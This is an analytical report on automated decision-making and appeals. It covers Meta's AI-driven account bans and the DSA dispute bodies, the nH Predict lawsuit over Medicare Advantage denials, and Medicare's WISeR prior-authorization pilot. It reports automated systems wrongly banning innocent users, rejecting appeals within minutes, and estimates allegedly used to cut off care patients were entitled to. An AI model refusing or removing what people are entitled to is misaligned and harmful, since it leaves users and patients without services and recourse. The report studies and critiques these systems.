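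A former London teacher called Ryan spent a month appealing against the same accusation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience.

The owner of a children's gym in California lost his business accounts, his personal account and an account for his dog. His appeals failed, and he got the accounts back with the help of a television station (ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025)).

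Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Complaints alone can't show whether there was one, because people who did break the rules also complain and reporters choose sympathetic cases. Meta's own data are better evidence that mistakes increased. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reports that the share of content Meta restored after removing it as child exploitation or nudity rose from 1.41% to 13.66% in a year. Those figures cover posts rather than accounts, and Meta warns that it decides some appeals in a later quarter than the removal.

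Such an accusation is unusually damaging. Several of the people who spoke to the BBC worried that the police would come. Schauer and Zeckhauser's reasoning implies that this stigma calls for stronger proof. A temporary suspension with a neutral message could protect children while somebody checks the accusation, without telling innocent users that they are suspected of abuse.

### Bans and appeals in 2026

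The New York Times reported similar cases on 21 July 2026. One involved Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Meta accused them of fraud and deception, rejected their appeal after a week and told them they couldn't request another review. Meta never identified the offending post, according to Notebookcheck.

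Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. She could reach only chatbots, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on CBC's reporting.

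It is unclear how often a person reads these appeals. The Next Web reports that Meta planned to have AI handle them, but Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that expert teams make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. A rejection within minutes suggests that software made the decision, though a hurried reviewer could be as quick. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals and got no answer.

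Well-known users can get Meta's attention faster. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta blamed its automated protections (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). In Brazil, President Lula's campaign took Meta to the electoral court, accusing it of restricting his reach before the election. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring his opponent. Its filing listed, among other measures, human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta could hardly offer that to everyone, but it would have saved Ault a night of trying to appeal.

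### Meta's case for more automation

Meta removes a lot of real abuse. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), its platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. Meta also took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres during 2025. In the last quarter alone, it acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts (Meta, 2026), or about 73,000 for each of its roughly 15,000 reviewers.

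Meta (2026) announced in March that it would shift more enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to use each system only after that system had consistently outperformed current methods, and to keep people in "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. In an early test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

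By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Wallace, and Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by year-end. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who says the models still remove harmless content and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid change.

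Catching more violations while making fewer mistakes would be a real improvement, because moving the threshold alone can't achieve both. But "errors" could include missed violations as well as wrongful flags. In that case, both of Meta's figures could be correct even if the AI flagged more innocent people. In this invented example, reviewers and the AI each judge 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are violations:

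| Result | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 700 | 770 |
| Violations missed | 300 | 230 |
| Innocent cases wrongly flagged | 100 | 118 |
| All errors | 400 | 348 |

The AI catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors, but it wrongly flags 18% more innocent cases. Meta may have counted only wrongful flags as errors. If so, innocent users do benefit, but the published percentages don't show whether it did.

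They also can't be used to work out how many people Meta wrongly bans. A 13% reduction could mean 87 mistakes instead of 100, or 870,000 instead of a million. If the AI also reviews 15% more cases than people did, the total number of mistakes stays about the same. The tests measured how well the models enforce content rules, but a ban can also depend on old strikes or a link to another account.

Meta publishes error rates for the posts it removes, but these don't cover account bans. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but about one in ten removals. Both figures can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

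A Meta spokesman told the Times that Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts the paper asked about. If so, those cases aren't evidence against the new models. But the new models' test results don't explain why the appeals process failed to correct the older tools' mistakes.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent ban, in a case Meta had referred to it. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban because the images were credible threats of severe violence.

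The same case shows the harm of acting too late. Meta identified the threats only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew. The Board pointed out that a target without such connections would have had no recourse. Wrongly banned users who could reach Meta only through a reporter had much the same problem.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many commenters said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these reports anecdotal but thought many of them involved bans for a single violation, where one automated mistake can make someone lose everything on the account.

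The Board set out principles for all social media companies. Companies should tell a banned user which rule she broke and what part automation played, and let her explain in writing why the ban is wrong. In the Board's view, an appeal isn't effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The Board also wanted penalties between a warning and a permanent ban, such as a period in which the user can read but not post.

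Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. The company welcomed the decision, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. People whose accounts Meta has disabled still can't appeal to the Board themselves.

### Three steps under the Digital Services Act

Users in the EU have another route under the Digital Services Act. It starts with Article 17, which requires a platform that restricts someone's content or account to send a statement of reasons that is clear and specific and tells the user how to challenge the decision. Ströbele Romero found that Meta often tells people only that they broke a rule, without saying which one, though Meta told her that its explanations comply with the Act.

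The user can then complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. Meta would break this rule if its software rejected an EU user's complaint with no human involved, but the user would have little way of proving this because she sees only the rejection.

Article 21 lets her take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The platform pays most or all of the cost and must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling. She can also go to court, but that costs far more than most people would spend to recover an Instagram account.

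The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed about 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions. The figure also covers every kind of moderation on every platform, so it doesn't measure how often banned Meta users win their appeals.

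### Rulings without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the outside bodies. Ireland's media regulator certified it, and a one-time grant from the Oversight Board's trust paid for its launch, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. It now charges platforms a fee for each case and says it is independent of Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe began accepting suspension cases in June 2025. When someone challenges a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that led to it, which it needs to review the case. If the platform doesn't supply the post within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, shows that suspension cases rarely get a proper review.

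| Account suspension disputes, to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests for review | More than 14,000 |
| Eligible disputes | More than 5,000 |
| Eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram | More than 4,600 |
| Of these, cases in which Meta supplied the content | Fewer than 100 |
| Decided after reviewing content, all platforms | Fewer than 150 |

Meta therefore supplied the content in about 2% of its eligible cases. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the post, even when the user has given all the agreed details, and sometimes send only the short description on the user's profile. In other cases, they argue that the Act doesn't cover bans for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, but the centre disagrees.

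Some bans may not involve such a post. Most of the eligible users had lost their accounts under the platforms' "account policies", and Meta's policy lets it ban someone just for owning another disabled account. But Meta must have had some reason for each ban, and it could send the evidence for that instead.

The centre also can't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, impersonation or hacked accounts. A European in Lucia's or Rodney's position would probably have had to seek help elsewhere.

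### What a default decision proves

A default decision shows only that the platform didn't produce the material, not that the ban was wrong. If a platform bans 80 people who broke the rules and 20 who didn't, then sends nothing, all 100 can win by default.

Across all types of dispute, including complaints about posts that platforms left up, the centre issued 7,378 default decisions and reviewed the content in 2,907 cases. It ruled for users in 88% of cases counting defaults, and in 59% of the cases where it reviewed the content. Among reviewed suspension cases, the figure was only about 35%. Citing the 88% alone would greatly exaggerate the evidence that platforms made mistakes.

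The 35% isn't a reliable error rate for suspensions either. It comes from fewer than 150 cases, and platforms may find it easier to supply a post when the violation is obvious. Nobody outside the platforms can tell whether the other users had stronger or weaker cases.

Default decisions put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, much as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. But the centre can't penalise a platform that ignores its rulings, whereas Uber faced daily penalties for ignoring the court's order. Users wait an average of 65 days for a decision, and every week the centre hears from people frustrated that winning their case hasn't helped them.

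### How many accounts came back

Platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they follow its decisions, so it can't say how many users got their accounts back. The closest figures come from User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 7% of complainants against Meta's platforms got what they wanted, compared with 53% at LinkedIn and 69% at TikTok. Two of its authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more.

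Meta's handling matched the ruling in a higher share of cases, about 13%, because that figure includes cases where User Rights agreed with Meta and nothing had to change. Both figures also cover disputes about individual posts. If the 7% rate applied to the 4,600 eligible suspension disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, at most about 320 people would have recovered their accounts, but the actual number could be well above or below that.

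The procedure can work when a platform takes part. In March 2025 a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the centre found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. The centre recommended restoring the post and removing the strike from the user's account, and TikTok confirmed that it had done both.

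## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and care after hospital

Americans who appeal a private Medicare insurer's refusal to cover nursing facility care nearly always win. By contrast, few Europeans who challenge Meta's decisions get what they want. But most Medicare patients never appeal, and those who do may have to wait in hospital for a decision. UnitedHealth, one of the largest of these insurers, also faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say the estimate replaced doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says the software doesn't make coverage decisions, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

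### Private Medicare and prior authorization

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly and mostly checks their bills afterwards. More than half of the people on Medicare now have the private alternative, Medicare Advantage. The government pays an insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, and the insurer must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers except hospice care. Many plans add benefits such as dental care.

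The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* notes that the insurer receives the same amount no matter how much care a member uses. This gives the insurer a reason to avoid wasteful treatment, but also to refuse treatment that a member needs.

Its main tool is prior authorization, an approval that a patient or doctor must obtain before the insurer will cover a treatment. This was rare until the 1980s. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), only 14% of employee health plans required it for hospital admissions in 1983. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. Traditional Medicare still rarely uses prior authorization,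 apart from a new pilot that tests AI tools for making these decisions.

Insurers are particularly interested in post-acute care, the treatment people receive after a hospital stay, because it is expensive. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy to people who aren't ready to go home. It paid an average of $24,000 for a stay in an inpatient rehabilitation facility, which provides more intensive therapy after a stroke or brain injury, and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, which treats people with several serious conditions.

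An insurer can refuse to pay for admission to one of these places, or it can approve the admission and stop paying partway through the stay. Patients can appeal in either case. When a patient appeals a refused prior authorization, the insurer first reconsiders its own decision. If it refuses again, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer hired by the government. The patient can then continue to a hearing, an appeals council and a federal judge.

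### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that also works for rival insurers. It compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how long she will need to stay. UnitedHealth says it began using the software on 1 July 2019, and only for skilled nursing facilities. However, a January 2022 presentation quoted in the Senate report describes a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". If that was normal practice, the software could also have influenced whether a patient went to a nursing facility at all.

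An estimate like this can be accurate for a group but wrong for a person in it. Suppose that among 100 people with similar fractures, half are ready to go home by day 17 and the rest need longer. Seventeen days is a good estimate of the typical stay, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut off the other half too early. The estimate may also reflect insurers' past decisions. If earlier patients left when their insurers stopped paying, their records show how long they stayed, but not how long they needed to stay.

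The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth relied on these predictions instead of having a doctor decide how much care each patient needed. They call the results "generic recommendations" that fail to consider a patient's individual needs, according to *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, a summary of their complaint. Patients on these plans are typically entitled to up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay.

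UnitedHealth replies that the lawsuit has a "faulty premise", because the company doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. It has told the Senate that any final denial on medical grounds must come from a physician. The lawsuit's account and UnitedHealth's could both be true if a doctor signed every denial but usually followed the estimate. The Senate report warns that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp what an algorithm recommends. Comparing the estimated date with the date cover ended, across thousands of stays, would show how often doctors departed from the estimate.

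### Why only the contract claims survived

Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealthcare plan, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He was receiving physical therapy in early July when the insurer denied further coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits these facts. It also admits that people appealed on Lokken's behalf and that his plan did not cover the care he received after the denial. It disputes most of the other allegations or says the company doesn't know enough to answer them.

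Lokken has since died, and his estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The case now concerns eight patients, and the plaintiffs seek to represent many more. Their original claims included unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, both based on state law. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides much state law on Medicare Advantage plans.

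Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. UnitedHealthcare had said in its Evidence of Coverage, the document that gives each member the plan's terms, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Tunheim held that a court could decide whether the company had kept that promise without ruling on Medicare law. He later clarified that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of the document's terms.

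The case therefore depends more on who made the decisions than on whether they were medically right. The plaintiffs could prove that Lokken needed more therapy and still lose if a physician actually made the decision to stop paying for it. The ruling also gives little protection to members of other plans, because an insurer whose documents don't specify who decides would have made no promise about it.

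### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to first consider only the named patients and decide whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles the exchange of evidence, refused. The two sides kept arguing about what the company had to hand over, and she ruled on that on 9 March in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

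| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals |
| Savings it expected on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | Its general revenue and profits |
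| Files on government investigations of its AI in post-acute care | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Records of its AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth staff |

Elkins also ordered the company to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations. These may be the most revealing documents in the case because they could show whether naviHealth rewarded staff for keeping stays close to the estimate or punished them for exceeding it. If it did either, a doctor's signature would be poor evidence of independent judgement; otherwise, UnitedHealth's account would be more believable.

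Withholding the source code makes sense for a contract claim, because code can't show whether a doctor followed the software's estimate. But without the code and the data, the plaintiffs' experts can't run the model on other patients to check whether its estimates are too short. UnitedHealth must hand over its own analyses of nH Predict, which may include accuracy tests, but outsiders would then depend on the tests the company chose to run.

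The company had until 30 March to produce the documents. It asked for another month because of the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records, and the plaintiffs didn't object, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

### A new defence in August

The plaintiffs want UnitedHealth to repay part of the premiums, in addition to compensating them for the denials. They argue that members paid for doctors to review their claims but software did it instead, so their plans were worth less than they cost. This theory suits a class action because a lawyer could calculate one overpayment for everyone without examining each patient's medical file.

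On 10 August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine. Under this rule, courts generally won't award damages that amount to changing a price a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to the federal agency that runs Medicare, so UnitedHealth can argue that a court shouldn't recalculate the resulting premiums.

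The plaintiffs objected mainly to the timing. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier, and the company had known about their overpayment claim since 2023. The plaintiffs also cited an earlier case in which Tunheim's court held that the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer hadn't disclosed to the regulator. That ruling could matter here if UnitedHealth's bids didn't mention how it used nH Predict.

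Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September after a hearing, according to the minutes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). The decision lets UnitedHealth make the argument but doesn't mean the argument is right. If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs could still seek compensation for the denials, but they might have to prove each patient's loss separately.

The same ruling gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to present their experts. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), they have until 31 December to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because the docket kept by Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September. Even on the May schedule, a trial would come more than five years after Lokken's injury. Another of the eight patients, William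 Hull, died in February 2026, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026).

### Denials before and after the software

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, its denial rate in 2022 was nine times as high as in 2019.

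The rise is large, but the figures don't cleanly compare the periods before and after nH Predict was introduced. UnitedHealth was already using the software in the second half of 2019, so all three overall figures come from after its introduction. They also include rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. The nursing-facility figures are more relevant, but 2019 includes time both before and after the software was introduced.

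UnitedHealthcare also tested a separate "Auto Authorization Model" in early 2021. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, reviews were faster and denials rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. That explanation may be correct, which would mean the earlier denial rate was too low, but the minutes alone can't establish it. The government also relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 because of the pandemic. A return to normal can't easily explain the whole increase in denials, though, since the denial rate for nursing facilities was far lower in 2019, before the pandemic.

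*Refusal of Recovery* doesn't determine how much of the increase came from software. It calls the data troubling whether they reflect predictive technology or human discretion, and accuses insurers of putting financial gain ahead of medical need. CVS, whose denial rate did not jump comparably, calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient facilities.

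In a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told UnitedHealthcare that little had changed. Its denial rate for nursing facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. A difference of 0.3 percentage points between a full year and a single month could easily be due to chance, though the senators describe it as an increase. The figures better support their other complaint, that the rate had stayed high despite the company's promises to reduce the burden of prior authorization.

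### What the 95% figure counts

The 2024 figure comes from the inspector general of the US health department, who published two reports on post-acute care in June 2026. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers. Those insurers have 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* from LeadingAge, an association of care providers.

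The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered. The 95% is therefore a share of appeals, and only about 17% of all the refusals ended in a reversal. It doesn't describe all post-acute care either. KFF gives the results for the other facilities:

| Facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
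|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 171 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 133 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 130 |

The 95% figure also excludes patients like Lokken, whose insurer stopped paying during treatment. LeadingAge notes that nursing facilities must submit two to four more requests per patient to continue care, and the inspector general didn't examine these requests. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how often it ends cover during a stay, how many of those patients win their appeals, and how soon those who win get another termination notice.

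Critics have also used the figures as evidence against naviHealth's software. The company handled half of all the nursing-facility requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. LeadingAge blames naviHealth's algorithm, but the gap in denial rates could also reflect different patients or different instructions from insurers. The reversal rate is weaker evidence, because insurers also reversed about 92% of the other appealed refusals, assuming people appealed those as often as naviHealth's.

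### Why won appeals don't give the error rate

As with appeals against online platforms, strong cases are more likely to be appealed, so the 95% can't be taken as the error rate for all nursing-facility denials.

Out of 1,000 denials, 180 led to appeals, of which 171 succeeded and nine failed. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail, at least 171 denials were wrong. If all 820 denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, the total would be 991. The published figures therefore fit any error rate from about 17% to 99%.

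The following invented cases would all produce exactly the same official statistics:

| Per 1,000 denials | Few errors | Many errors | Mostly errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| Wrongly denied patients who appeal and win | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| Rightly denied patients who appeal and lose | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Appeals won | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrongful denials left standing | 29 | 329 | 729 |

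In the first case, 86% of wrongly denied patients appeal, so appeals correct most of the mistakes. In the second, only about a third appeal, and 329 people either go without care that their plan should have covered or pay for it themselves. If more than 342 of the 1,000 denials are wrong, most of the wrongful denials are never overturned, even though nearly everyone who appeals wins.

The first case seems optimistic for people this ill. The Medicare Rights Center, which runs a helpline, often hears from callers who don't know how to begin an appeal or can't wait for the outcome. A decision took six days on average, and 17% of people waited ten days or more. Many stay in hospital while they wait, and their plan may charge them for each extra day. An 85-year-old with a broken hip might reasonably go home and accept fewer hours of therapy, even if she was entitled to the nursing facility.

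A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says the inspector general ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An insurer could correctly refuse an incomplete request and approve it once the hospital sends the rest, though the patient still loses the same six days. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their quality ratings, which suffer when an independent reviewer disagrees with a refusal they upheld.

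UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. Because nearly everyone who appeals wins, the result gives almost no information about the patient's condition. The denials mainly stop people who don't appeal, and an insurer can profit from this even if it grants every appeal. Of every 1,000 denials, 829 stand. At traditional Medicare's average price, those 829 would avoid about $13 million in nursing-facility bills, minus the cost of any care the insurer covers instead.

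According to the Senate report, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored in December 2022 whether machine learning could predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to approve strong cases at the start and spare patients the wait, or to refuse care to people who were unlikely to appeal. The report doesn't show that UnitedHealthcare did either.

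To measure the real error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general has examined individual cases before and found that large insurers refused post-acute care that traditional Medicare would have covered. LeadingAge reports that the office plans another review of sampled case files. Medicare's administrators expect to require insurers to report more detailed figures from 2027, but these will mostly be counts of requests, denials and appeals, so they won't show how many of the patients who gave up should have received care.

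## Medicare's WISeR pilot: contractors paid from averted spending

Such refusals were rare in traditional Medicare until January 2026, when the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In this six-year pilot, private companies use AI and clinicians to decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments. Each company reviews the requests from one state. It earns a share of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments it refuses, and nothing for those it approves.

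The pilot covers 13 services, which Washington senator Maria Cantwell lists in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. They include steroid injections for back pain, neck fusion surgery, bone cement for spinal fractures, implanted nerve stimulators, treatments for incontinence and impotence, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the selected services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

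### From request to decision

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the procedure in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). A doctor sends the patient's records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that normally handles Medicare's bills. The company's software and clinical staff compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. An approval is valid for 120 days. Before the company refuses a request, a clinician has to review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules. The company can also refuse a request because of a technical error or missing evidence. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

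The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The doctor then has several options:

- **Resubmit:** she can send the request again, with more evidence, as many times as she likes.
- **Talk to a reviewer:** when she resubmits, she can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.
- **Treat and appeal:** she can treat the patient anyway and send Medicare the bill. Medicare will deny the claim, and she or the patient can then use the ordinary appeals process.

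A formal appeal is therefore possible only after somebody has risked the cost of the treatment. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, Medicare also withholds payment for associated charges, so the sum at stake can exceed the price of the procedure. Greg Landsman, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, predicted in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* that doctors would either go bankrupt or stop providing the care. Members of private Medicare plans can at least appeal a refusal before treatment.

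Doctors can also skip the request, treat the patient and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays. Doctors then have 45 days to supply the records. The patient avoids a delay, but the doctor provides the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay for it.

Since July 2026, doctors with good records have been able to get an exemption from the checks for at least a year. They need at least ten requests and an approval rate of 90%, a threshold the company can lower but not raise. But the company's own decisions determine who reaches the threshold, and it earns nothing from requests by exempt doctors.

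### What a denial earns

CMS calculates the payment for each denial from four numbers. The first is a benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently spent on an encounter involving that treatment in the area, excluding the patient's share. CMS reduces it by the proportion of claims for the treatment that Medicare already denied on medical grounds in 2025, because the company can't take credit for savings that predate it. The company gets 25% of the rest, adjusted for its quality score:

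payment = benchmark × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

A company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points receives its full payment. A company that earns 60% to 84% loses 5% of its payment, and one that earns less than 60% loses 10%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the pilot's records, found the same reductions in a guide to the companies' reporting duties. Some coverage, including Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*, puts the companies' share of the savings at up to 20%, but the current guide sets it at 25%.

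Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and Medicare already denied 5% of claims. With a full quality score, the company earns the following:

| Decision | What happens next | Company earns |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Patient gets the treatment | $0 |
| Correct denial | Denial stands | $237.50 |
| Wrong denial | Doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins | $0 |
| Wrong denial | Doctor treats the patient and wins an appeal | $0, after any repayment |
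| Wrong denial | Doctor or patient gives up | $237.50 |

The company earns as much from a wrong denial that nobody reverses as from a correct one. Even at the lowest quality score, it would earn $213.75 from either.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this design discourages wrong denials because the company must review every resubmission at its own expense and gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment. But these costs can be small compared with the gain. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 break Medicare's rules. If it denies only those, it earns $47,500. If it also denies 200 valid requests, and half of those doctors give up, 300 denials stand, and it earns $64,125 even at the lowest quality score. Reviewing the other 100 requests again at $40 each costs $4,000, so the company still makes $12,625 more than if it had denied only the requests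 that broke the rules.

If repeat reviews cost nothing, the company would profit from its errors once 23 wrong denials stood. Because of the 120-day limit, the company also keeps its payment for a first denial if the doctor gives up in March and succeeds with a new request in August.

The quality reduction is too small to be much of a deterrent, but CMS also audits decisions and can withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot, which could cost the company years of income. How well these penalties deter wrong denials depends on how many the audits catch and how CMS responds.

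Private Medicare insurers also gain from refusing care, but their members can switch plans, while a patient in traditional Medicare can't choose another reviewer for her state. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, whatever they decide. Paying the WISeR companies that way would remove the reward for wrong denials, but it would also give them less reason to look for waste.

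### Waste, fraud and the price of skin substitutes

CMS defends the pilot by arguing that doctors have the opposite incentive to the contractors, since traditional Medicare pays them for each service, which it says often leads to unnecessary treatment. Unneeded surgery can also injure patients, so a correct denial may protect someone as well as save money. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of American health spending. It also expects software to speed up the easy approvals. In a notice about the pilot, CMS (2025) reported that some private plans could approve services with very clear criteria almost instantly.

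Skin substitutes are the clearest example of the problem. Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and government inspectors found unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of spending on the services in the pilot.

But prior authorization limits how often doctors use a treatment, not what it costs. According to KFF, use of skin substitutes rose by 84% over those five years, while the average price per service rose by 820%. In January 2026 CMS set a national rate of about $127 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects the new rate to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%, with or without WISeR.

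KFF expected the pilot's effects to be modest in its first year because the six states have only about a fifth of the patients who use the selected services, and those services will cost roughly $3 billion a year nationwide if the price cut works as planned. That estimate concerns total spending and the number of people affected, so the effect on a patient who is denied treatment could still be large. Most of those affected want pain relief, since 86% of the people who used these services in 2024 had orthopaedic pain treatments.

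### Denials in the first three months

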